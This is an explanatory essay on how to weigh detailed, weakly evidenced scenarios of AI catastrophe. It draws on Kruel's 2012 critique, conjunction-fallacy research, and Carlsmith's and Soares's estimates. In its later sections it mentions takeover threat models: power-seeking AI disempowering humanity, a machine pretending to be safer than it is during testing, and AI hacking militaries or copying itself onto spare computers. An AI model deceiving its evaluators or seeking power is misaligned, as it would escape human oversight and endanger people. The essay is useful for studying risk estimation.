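# Should detailed, weakly evidenced scenarios of AI catastrophe guide decisions when reasoning is limited?

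## The objection and where it came from

People who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually describe a scenario in which someone builds a machine as capable as a human, the machine improves itself, its makers lose control of it, and humanity suffers or dies out. Critics object that such scenarios are long chains of guesses, and that a person with little time and few ways to check them should not base important decisions on them. The dispute draws on probability theory, the theory of rational choice and computer science. The central question is how much weight someone who cannot think everything through should give to a detailed but poorly evidenced possibility.

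Alexander Kruel put the objection bluntly in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012), posted that March on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning and AI. He wrote that the case for giving money to the Singularity Institute consisted mainly of "highly specific, conjunctive, non-evidence-backed speculations on possible bad outcomes". A conjunctive speculation describes an outcome that happens only if several conditions all hold.

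Kruel, who used the name XiXiDu, got the phrase from someone else. In the comments under the post, he listed it with two harsher lines and said that all three came straight out of emails from people who knew a lot more than he did, but he didn't name them. By his count he had written to more than 400 AI researchers and computer scientists, so it is easy to believe that one of them sent him the line. But without the expert's name or reasons, it counts for little as testimony, so the argument Kruel built around it has to be judged on its own merits.

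### The Singularity Institute and its donors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small American nonprofit. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also founded LessWrong. *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the Institute's mission as reducing the risks from AI that far exceeds human abilities. Several readers had asked GiveWell what a donation to the Institute was worth. Kruel's post also addressed where someone who wants to do as much good as possible should donate.

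Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) made the Institute's own case in *Intelligence Explosion*. They argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if people create such AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. They also argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

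GiveWell answered two months after Kruel's post. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, its then co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky (2012), declined to recommend the charity. He thought the Institute's argument skipped important steps and made major unjustified assumptions. He also doubted its remedy. Even if the Institute built a superhuman machine with goals it believed safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for the machine's safety, he put the chance of a disastrous result above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. Yet he called the reduction of existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, a fairly promising area for philanthropy. A donor could therefore take the danger seriously and still refuse to fund the charity,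 and Kruel's post also treats these as separate questions.

### Kruel's nine premises

Kruel held that the five premises about the intelligence explosion must all be true for it to happen, and gave reasons to doubt each.

- **P1: fast, dangerous self-improvement is logically possible.** Mathematical limits might mean that even the best algorithms gain less and less from extra computing power. Kruel also doubted that computation alone could overpower a civilisation. He imagined sending 100 eminent scientists and military strategists back to ancient Rome with machine guns. The Romans would adapt, and the visitors would run out of ammunition with no industry to make more.
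- **P2: it is physically possible.** The best theories of intelligence are highly abstract, and nobody knows how much they reveal about machines that someone could build.
- **P3: it is economically feasible.** Kruel's comparison was antimatter. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but by the figure he cited it would take 2 billion years to produce.
- **P4: it is the default result of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI)**, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Take a machine meant to design paperclips that ends up taking over the universe. Its makers would have to be skilled enough to build such a thing and yet forget to limit the time, space and energy it may use.
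- **P5: people will develop AGI quickly.** If development is gradual, people may be able to learn from small mistakes before they face large ones.

Kruel wrote the probability of an explosion as the probability that P1 to P5 are all true, and added that many more conditions would have to hold. He concluded that the case is "not disjunctive, but rather strongly conjunctive". A disjunctive risk can come about by any one of several routes, so each further route makes it more likely, whereas each further condition on a conjunctive scenario makes it less likely or leaves its probability unchanged.

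The other four premises concern the charity, and Kruel considered them taking the first five as given. P6 is that the Institute can solve the problem of "friendly AI", a superhuman machine whose goals suit human beings. P7 is that the Institute's work does not itself raise the risk, for instance by solving problems that make AGI easier to build or by producing findings that someone then steals. P8 is that the outcome will not be worse than extinction, as it might be if a not-quite-friendly machine made life a lasting misery or if the Institute's own people turned out to be selfish once they had such power. P9 is that it makes sense to support the Institute now. Here Kruel quoted Karnofsky's remark that producing knowledge useful only in the very distant future is probably a waste of effort, since by then someone will have tools that produce it far more efficiently.

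Commenters replied that several of the nine premises overlap or are unnecessary, and Kruel admitted that he had counted some probabilities twice. He also wrote that if he were allocating the world's resources, he would give existential risk researchers, including the Institute, their share. He would choose something else only as a donor limited to a single cause. He described his opinion as highly volatile and said he had at times thought the Institute was the best choice. Kruel was therefore arguing against putting this cause first, a much weaker claim than that nobody should work on it.

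### Probability, expected value and limited reasoners

A calculation in the post shows most of the concepts needed to follow the dispute. A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or 0% to 100%, that measures how likely something is. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second given the first.

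Kruel supposed that unfriendly AI has a 60% chance of wiping out humanity and that some other danger has a 10% chance. If, for illustration, research would prevent 5% of the otherwise fatal outcomes from AI and 30% of those from the other danger, then research on either one has a 3% chance of saving humanity (0.6 × 0.05 for AI and 0.1 × 0.3 for the other danger).

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If we count only the roughly 7 billion people alive in 2012, research on AI has a 3% chance of saving 7 billion lives and a 97% chance of saving none, so its expected value is 210 million lives. The rival research has the same expected value. Kruel's point was that a danger six times as likely is no better a cause if it is also six times as hard to avert.

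The same arithmetic also works against him. If the chance that AI research succeeds is cut from 5% to one in a million, its expected value is still 4,200 lives. A scenario with high enough stakes therefore cannot be dismissed just because it is improbable. The extreme case is a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates the calculation. Karnofsky reported that people often defended donations to the Institute by arguing that even an "infinitesimal chance" of its being right would be enough. He rejected that argument and noted that prominent representatives of the Institute seemed to reject it too.

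The example has only two projects, each of which either works or fails, but a real decision has more possible consequences than anyone could list. A limited reasoner (often called a "bounded agent") is a person or machine with finite time, memory and computing power, and every actual reasoner is one. In a companion post, *Should we discount extraordinary implications?*, Kruel described what happens when such a reasoner tries to take every vast value and every low probability into account. The remote effects of the smallest act begin to matter, as when a butterfly's wingbeat alters the weather, and he said he could not cope with that as a "computationally bounded" agent. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *a belief propagation graph*, he also told the LessWrong writer Wei Dai that methods that provably work with unlimited resources can fail badly when used by reasoners with limited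 ones.

### The objection as an argument

Kruel never set out his reasoning as a single argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from his posts and comments. The first two premises come mainly from the post on charitable giving, and the other two mainly from the companion post.

1. Scenarios of AI catastrophe are conjunctions of many conditions, so they are improbable.
2. Each condition has little evidence behind it, so nobody can trust the probability that the calculation yields.
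3. A limited reasoner can examine only a few of the possible scenarios and cannot compute their expected value.
4. Such a reasoner does better to discount these scenarios than to act on a calculation of their expected value.

Therefore such scenarios should not drive a limited reasoner's decisions.

Kruel used Premise 1 to answer Yudkowsky's demand that anyone who rejects a conclusion ought to be able to point to the premise or step that is wrong. He replied that he could think every premise probable and still think the conclusion improbable, provided there are enough premises. This is correct as a point about probability, but it doesn't establish that AI catastrophe depends on many premises all being true. One commenter on *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a question Kruel had posted in November 2011, replied that any event can be written as either a disjunction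 or a conjunction.

The complaint about evidence has lasted longest. The philosopher David Thorstad still presses a version of it against longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, lists "Insufficient Evidence" among the challenges they face. In 2012 a commenter put the chance that AI would seriously damage or destroy civilisation at perhaps 50% if nobody worked much on preventing it. He wrote that if an asteroid had the same chance of striking the Earth, he would be running up to people and shouting at them to build defences, and that even at 10% he would feel some obligation to help stop it. Kruel agreed that 50% would justify spending a large part of the world's resources, but he disputed where the number came from. He argued that one cannot start from a conjecture, call it 50% because there is no evidence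 either way, and then multiply by enormous stakes, since the same procedure would favour any random idea with a large enough payoff over theories backed by evidence.

Kruel had a subtler worry about long chains of inference. If Y is almost certain given X, then X and Y together are about as probable as X alone. A person can therefore go from "AI is dangerous" to claims about the fate of whole galaxies with almost no loss of probability, while the stakes grow with every step. Kruel accepted the mathematics, but he objected that the value of the last step then justifies the action, even though there is no evidence for the last several steps. He admitted that he could not identify the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

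That leaves premise 4, which is the least secure of the four because it makes a comparison. A commenter objected that if a formal method is more reliable than intuition, its flaws are a reason to look for a better method and a poor reason to fall back on intuition. Kruel answered that he had no clue how to choose between the two, only a feeling that something was wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, he suggested starting with the action that the formal theory recommends, reducing its estimated value as far as intuition suggests, and taking the action if it still comes out best. This is a mild form of discounting, and it would sometimes still let a catastrophe scenario determine the decision.

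### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that such scenarios should not drive decisions can rest on three different beliefs. Kruel expressed all three at various times, so he and his critics often talked past each other.

On one reading, the objection is that the risk is small. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, from November 2011, Kruel asks whether intelligence outperforms blind evolution by enough to make the probability of an explosion "easily larger than 1%", and answers, "I don't think so." This is an empirical claim that better estimates could refute. Even if it is true, it does not settle what to do, as the example of the 4,200 lives above shows.

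In other passages Kruel held that the size of the risk is unknown. He wrote in the same post that nobody can tell whether greater intelligence keeps bringing benefits or quickly meets diminishing returns. Someone who believes this cannot justifiably call the risk small, because ignorance about diminishing returns is compatible with a high probability as well as a low one. Moving from "there is no good evidence for this" to "this is unlikely" requires a separate argument.

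The remaining possibility is that the scenarios are a bad guide to action whatever their probability. Under the companion post, Kruel agreed that the chance of badly made AI wiping out humanity is at least 20%, so he evidently did not think the danger negligible. This need not contradict his doubts about 1%, which concerned only an intelligence explosion, not every way that AI could kill people. He distrusted the calculation that others based on the 20%. His example was a comparison between AI research and environmental charities that depended on the value of someday colonising the Hercules supercluster, a vast group of galaxies.

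In practice, this left little to disagree about in 2012. A commenter said that people on LessWrong were mostly urging one another to do research or fund it, and asked which drastic actions Kruel had in mind. Kruel replied that he supported the Institute and was mainly worried about the future, when a belief in imminent danger might give people an enormous incentive to do something stupid.

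## What each added condition does to a probability

Kruel's first premise, that scenarios of AI catastrophe are improbable because so many conditions have to hold, starts from an undisputed theorem called the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called it perhaps the simplest law of probability. A and B together can never be more probable than B alone, because every way for both to happen is also a way for B to happen. This is true whether or not A and B are related.

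The rule gives only a ceiling. For the actual number one needs the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A,B)

Here P(B|A) is the conditional probability of B given A, and the last factor is the probability of C given that A and B both hold. Multiplying P(A), P(B) and P(C) instead works only if the three are independent, meaning that learning about one tells you nothing about the others. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%. If they are independent, both hold with probability 25%. If B holds in 90% of the cases where A does, the probability is 45%. If A guarantees B, it is 50%, so adding B does not lower it. A condition can therefore be very doubtful by itself and still barely lower the total, because the chain rule uses its probability given that everything earlier in the list is true.

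### Why detail persuades

People often break the conjunction rule without noticing. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

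Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. When they removed the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule.

Students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", so Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling that out. When they reworded the option as a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller more probable. When they asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error of rating the feminist bank teller more probable.

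Psychologists have continued to argue about whether people read "probable" in a looser, everyday sense. One of the 1983 experiments did not use the word. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Yet 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because it had more green.

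In the experiment closest to the AI debate, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them analysts who made forecasts for a living. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although their scenario required an additional event.

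Tversky and Kahneman suspected that forecasters in this position drift towards an easier question. They judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland, and that judgment raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. In chain-rule terms, they let P(B|A) stand in for P(A) × P(B|A). Someone who reads a story of AI catastrophe in which each step follows naturally from the last could make the same mistake. Steps that follow naturally have high conditional probabilities, but the whole story can still be very improbable if its first step is.

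However, each forecaster saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory estimates, and we can't tell from the experiment which average was wrong. The mention of Poland may have inflated the 0.47%, in which case we should distrust detailed stories. Or 0.14% may have been too low because the forecasters who read the bare statement failed to think of Poland, or of anything else that might cause a break. In that case, we should distrust our low estimates of outcomes for which nobody has told us a story.

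Yudkowsky mainly drew the first lesson. In *Burdensome Details*, he warned against futurists who tell long, plausible stories about the future, and against readers who accept a whole set of claims because a few of them have support. He advised taking each detail separately and asking how anyone knows it. If a futurist describes a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to sign a treaty, for example, the reader should ask how he knows it will be China. Yudkowsky wanted forecasters to recoil at the word "and" and to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. His essay was thus a good statement of the complaint that Kruel later brought against the Singularity Institute.

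Penalizing each added detail is a sound habit, but calculating the penalty needs care. Yudkowsky suggested measuring improbability in bits, where each bit halves the probability, and adding them up. In his example, one bit for Ronald Reagan cutting support for local governments plus four bits for his supporting unwed mothers gives five bits, or a probability of 1 in 32. Adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the two probabilities, which is right only if the policies are independent or the second figure already assumes the first. No fixed penalty for the word "and" can be correct in general, because the right penalty for a detail is its conditional probability, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

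Yudkowsky also remarked that it might have helped the forecasters to think of reasons the two countries would break off relations, because the prediction with no stated reason includes a break for any reason.

### Kruel's list under the chain rule

Kruel's formula for an intelligence explosion is fine as notation, but problems arise when a reader gives the five premises separate probabilities and multiplies them. Two commenters on *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* responded with the chain rule, and others checked which premises add anything.

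P1, P2 and P3 amount to one condition, because whatever is economically feasible (P3) must be physically possible (P2), and whatever is physically possible must be logically possible (P1). P4, that an explosion is the default result of building AGI, is not necessary, because things that are not the default also happen. P5, that people will develop AGI quickly, is not necessary either, since the explosion could come in a thousand years. Solving friendly AI (P6) is also unnecessary, because the Institute might do its job by preventing anyone from building a dangerous machine. P9, that it makes sense to support the Institute now, is the conclusion of the argument.

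Suppose, for illustration, that P1 has a probability of 80%, P2 65% and P3 50%, and that P4 and P5 each have a 50% chance given everything before them. Multiplying all five gives 6.5%, but P3 already contains P1 and P2, so only P3, P4 and P5 should be multiplied, which gives 12.5%. If an explosion can happen without P4 and P5, the premises give only a range for its probability. It is at most 50%, because P3 is necessary, and at least 12.5% if the five premises together are enough to produce an explosion. Kruel denied that they are enough, and if he was right, the premises set only the upper limit of 50%.

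The pseudonymous writer gwern objected more generally that if we cap our confidence in every claim, a theory's maximum probability depends on how finely we divide it. Suppose someone holds that no claim about such matters deserves more than 99% confidence. A theory with two parts can then have a probability of at most 0.99², or 98%. If we split each part into three finer claims with the same limit, the maximum falls to 0.99⁶, or 94%, even though the theory hasn't changed. According to gwern, someone had estimated the prospects of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) this way, counting the trip to the hospital as a separate step and giving no step more than 99%, and had concluded that it was a ludicrously bad idea.

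Splitting a claim into parts does not itself cause an error, but refusing to give any part a probability above 99% can. If a claim has a probability of 99% and someone divides it into three equally doubtful parts, each part must have a conditional probability of about 99.7% for the product to be 99%. A person who caps each part at 99% will get a lower probability by multiplying the parts than by judging the claim as a whole. These two probabilities are incoherent, and betting on them can lose money. Someone who will buy a $1 bet on the claim for 98 cents and sell the same bet for 94 cents loses 4 cents each time an opponent takes both offers.

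If a closer look at a premise reveals a real reason for doubt, the overall probability should fall. gwern objected to a fall that comes only from counting premises. Kruel replied that he meant each premise to add a further penalty, and another commenter answered that he should then state only the additional part, as in the chain rule.

Jenner raised the same objection in a later dispute, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum replying to someone who had multiplied probabilities to reach an estimate below 1 in 10,000. He wrote that splitting a claim into subclaims, giving each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplying them often doesn't work, because different ways of splitting the claim can yield almost any result one likes. He allowed that there are exceptions. In the usual form of the error, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists many steps and gives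 each too low a conditional probability.

### What people leave out of a list

Splitting an event into conditions that must all hold makes its probability look smaller, while splitting it into alternative ways it could happen makes its probability look larger. People who see a short list of those ways tend to underestimate the ones that are missing.

The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and analysts rely on such trees to estimate the risks of technologies too new to have much of a record. In the study, college students saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each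 branch. Other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". For students whose tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, that share should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but it only doubled. These students attributed most of the missing failures to the three branches they could still see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

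A follow-up experiment matters more for estimates of catastrophe. People who saw a pruned tree, which listed fewer causes, also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start, even though the instructions had warned that the listed categories were probably incomplete. Fischhoff and colleagues also report in the abstract of *Fault Trees* that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects.

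It is less clear why the missing causes do not come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that people cannot think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that the credibility of the story they are given affects them. The last would partly excuse the error, since it is often sensible to assume that a list includes the main items. That defence is weaker for AI, because there is no record of past catastrophes to base the list on.

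Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler later built a general account of such results, *Support Theory* (1994). On this account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. A person weighs the support, or strength of evidence, that comes to mind for a hypothesis H against the support for its alternative A:

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

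Suppose the support for H is 2 and for A is 3, so the person judges H to be 40% probable. Now someone "unpacks" H by naming two ways it could come true. If each has support of 1.5, the total for H rises to 3 and the judged probability to 50%, without any new evidence. Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. When there are only two possibilities, the judgments still add up to 100%. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, who applied the theory to medical judgment, gave the example of death from natural and unnatural causes. With more possibilities, the separate judgments for the parts tend to add up to more than the judgment for the whole.

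Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people often make a simpler error, rating "A or B" as less likely than one of its two parts. Like the error about Linda, this cannot be correct. They showed that misreading "or" as "one but not both" did not explain the error. People seemed to be averaging the two likelihoods, so an unlikely alternative lowered their estimate when it should have raised it a little.

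Averaging cannot explain every such error, since Tversky and Kahneman found conjunctions that people ranked above both of their parts. But these experiments all show that the way a risk is described can raise or lower people's estimates even when the evidence stays the same. A critic who lists twenty conditions for catastrophe will make it seem too unlikely if he treats them as independent, and an advocate who lists twenty ways AI could kill people may make it seem too likely. The experiments don't show which side of the AI debate has the better estimates.

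### A story and the class it belongs to

The prediction that relations would break down after an invasion of Poland was one story, while the prediction that they would break down for any reason covered a class of stories that included it. A class is always at least as probable as any of its members, and it can be far more probable than any one of them. If 1,000 stories of AI catastrophe each have a probability of 0.03%, and no two can both come true, the probability that one of them comes true is 30%. Anyone who dismissed the danger because each story was so unlikely would be badly wrong, even though a bet on any particular story would almost certainly lose. For the same reason, a rule that ignores every outcome below some small probability gives different answers depending on how finely someone divides the outcomes.

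An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, also called *Burdensome Details*, says that each detail a claim includes needs supporting evidence, while the details it leaves open "can be summed over". The claim "AI will wipe out humanity" does not specify who builds the machine, where, or what weapon it uses, so doubts about whether the builder will be a paperclip factory or a bank do not count against it.

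In an exchange about this problem, Kruel asked for an outline of how a smarter-than-human machine was supposed to take over the world, and why nobody had provided one. gwern replied that people had offered dozens, from hacking armed forces to building molecular machines, and that a determined critic can find fault with any scenario at any level of detail. Without a story, the danger sounds like magic, but any story the defender gives has many conditions for the critic to point to.

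A detailed scenario can be useful without being a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman granted that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible or set bounds on its probability. A class of scenarios is at least as probable as any one scenario in it, and refuting that scenario removes only its share of the class's probability.

Some objections apply more broadly, to a whole class of scenarios. One commenter said he had massive doubts about the takeover scenarios and compared them to his doubts about a detailed plan for a space elevator made of candy canes. Revising that plan would not help, because the material is too weak. Kruel raised a similar doubt when he argued that a machine could not get the resources it would need to acquire more. If he is right, every scenario in which the machine starts with too few resources fails, whatever its other details. Critics of AI risk need objections of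 this kind.

### Shared conditions

Kruel insists that the case is conjunctive and the Institute that it is disjunctive, but their disagreement may be partly about wording. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in a draft that Kruel quoted in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes, which can come about by many paths. Karnofsky, also quoted there, thought the usefulness of the Institute's work depended on many questionable things. Yet he admitted that any prediction can be rephrased to sound like a product of indefinitely many conditions.

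"A or B" is false only when A and B are both false. If any one of five routes would lead to catastrophe on its own, then catastrophe is a disjunction and safety is a conjunction, because all five routes have to stay closed. An optimist who objects to long conjunctions is therefore relying on one too. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that both kinds of model are simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if two conditions both hold or if a third one does.

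In Kruel's example, Mary will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, thirsty or needs a coffee machine. These alternatives make a purchase sound likely, but she also needs money, and the shop has to be open. A commenter suggested writing such a case as a list of requirements that must all hold, each of which may be met in several ways. The list makes it easier to see what every route to the event requires, and the event cannot be more probable than any of those shared requirements.

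When several routes to catastrophe depend on the same condition, the overall chance of catastrophe can be lower even if each route's probability is unchanged. If five independent routes each have a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Now suppose all five routes need one shared condition with a probability of 20%, and that if it holds, each route independently has a 50% chance. Each route still has a probability of 10% (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%.

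| Number of routes, each 10% likely | Independent routes | Routes with a shared 20% condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 41% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 20% |

Each new route adds substantially to the danger if the routes are independent, but if they all share a condition, the total can never pass 20%, and routes after the first few add almost nothing. This is the strongest version of Kruel's point, and listing many ways for AI to go wrong does not answer it. But the whole estimate then depends on the shared condition. If that condition holds, the chance of catastrophe in the five-route case rises from 19% to 97%.

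The total also depends on whether every route needs the condition. If three of the five do and the other two are independent, the total is about 33%. Kruel took explosive self-improvement to be a condition of the danger as a whole. A commenter on the charity post replied that he had neglected other ways for a machine to pull ahead quickly. A few crucial improvements might give it a large advantage even if its self-improvement then stalled, or it might spread onto spare computers and run as many cooperating copies. These routes don't require explosive self-improvement, though they still require someone to build a machine with broad abilities first.

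## Step-by-step estimates of AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. He split the question into six premises, similar to those Kruel had listed nine years earlier, and gave each a conditional probability.

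The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
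|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
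| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith took the first figure from his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He was not certain of the second premise because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the work people want done.

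He found the third premise harder to assess. He expected it to be very hard to build a machine that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves safely in the circumstances it will meet, and they can restrict those circumstances and test the machine first. However, a machine might pretend to be safer than it is, or competition might push someone to deploy it despite warning signs.

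On premise 4, he thought the less responsible developers will probably deploy unsafe systems if they are tempting to deploy, although smaller accidents might stop this first. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control. He admitted that he had not thought much about premise 6.

Carlsmith called the result "highly-unstable". With the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. He also had a doubt similar to Kruel's. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions are generally wrong.

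In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. He may have been reconsidering premise 5, which he told a critic he had been thinking about revising. If AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do far worse. If he changed only premise 5, it would have to rise from 40% to about 78% to bring the total to 10%.

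### The multiple-stage fallacy

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* uses a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with three premises: that people can build APS systems, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to about 77%.

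Most of that gap is a disagreement about AI, but Soares also objected to the method. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability somewhere near 50%. The final estimate then depends mainly on the number of steps, with six giving about 1.6% and three giving 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

This is the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's standard example, recounted in the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction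 markets was 75%.

One surprising nomination does not prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The 25% figure is more telling, because a candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than he looked the previous summer, and so more likely to win the later ones. Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but according to Arbital, people find it hard to revise their beliefs enough in response to a success they have only imagined.

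A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and there is a 30% chance that humanity will handle AI badly. Each step independently has a 90% chance of happening if humanity handles AI badly and a 30% chance if it handles AI well. The overall probability of each step is then 48% (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), and multiplying the six together gives 1.2%. The correct answer is 16% (0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.3⁶). Once the first five steps have happened, humanity is almost certainly handling AI badly, so the sixth has a probability of 89%. Someone who has learned to distrust confident forecasts will be reluctant to write down a number that high.

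It is hard to tell how far Carlsmith made this mistake. If he had simply been drawn towards 50% on each premise, his three-premise estimate should have been about eight times as high as his six-premise one, but both came to 5%. However, he had deliberately made the two consistent, so their agreement is little evidence that he avoided the mistake. Soares ran the same check on his own estimates, and his quick figures for the six premises multiplied to 69%, against 77% for the three. He took this as a sign that even he had not pushed the later probabilities high enough.

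*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay Alex Bates posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, reports a small survey that gives a more direct test. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that someone builds AGI. He also asked them directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Their average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the averages for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question therefore lowered the answer by a fifth to a quarter, far less than in the example above. However, respondents answered both kinds of question on the same form, and some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other.

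Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the method "doomed" and recommending that people give it up altogether, because some events do need many unlikely things to happen. Carlsmith's example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities correctly gives that prediction a tiny chance. Carlsmith also pointed out that someone making a single overall guess can miss how many things have to go a certain way, as may have happened to the forecasters in Istanbul who judged an invasion and a diplomatic break together.

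A low estimate from multiplying the steps' probabilities is therefore sound if the outcome needs every step and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. To meet the second condition, Carlsmith suggested adding a premise for any underlying factor that would make several steps more likely. Silver, for example, could have asked first whether Trump was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included a sudden jump in capabilities, general incompetence in civilisation's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is "right about stuff in general". He doubted that everything is correlated, since the difficulty of making AI safe has little to do with when AI arrives.

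### Replacing single numbers with distributions

Bates ran his survey for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had said a 3% risk would be low enough for it to make major changes to its plans. He thought single numbers were misleading people. He borrowed his method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who had used it to explain why we see no alien civilisations even though common estimates imply that there should be many. A computer picks one survey answer at random for each step and multiplies the answers to get the risk in one world we might be living in. It repeats this 5,000 times.

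The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that gives less weight to a few very high results, corresponded to a risk of 1.6%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world.

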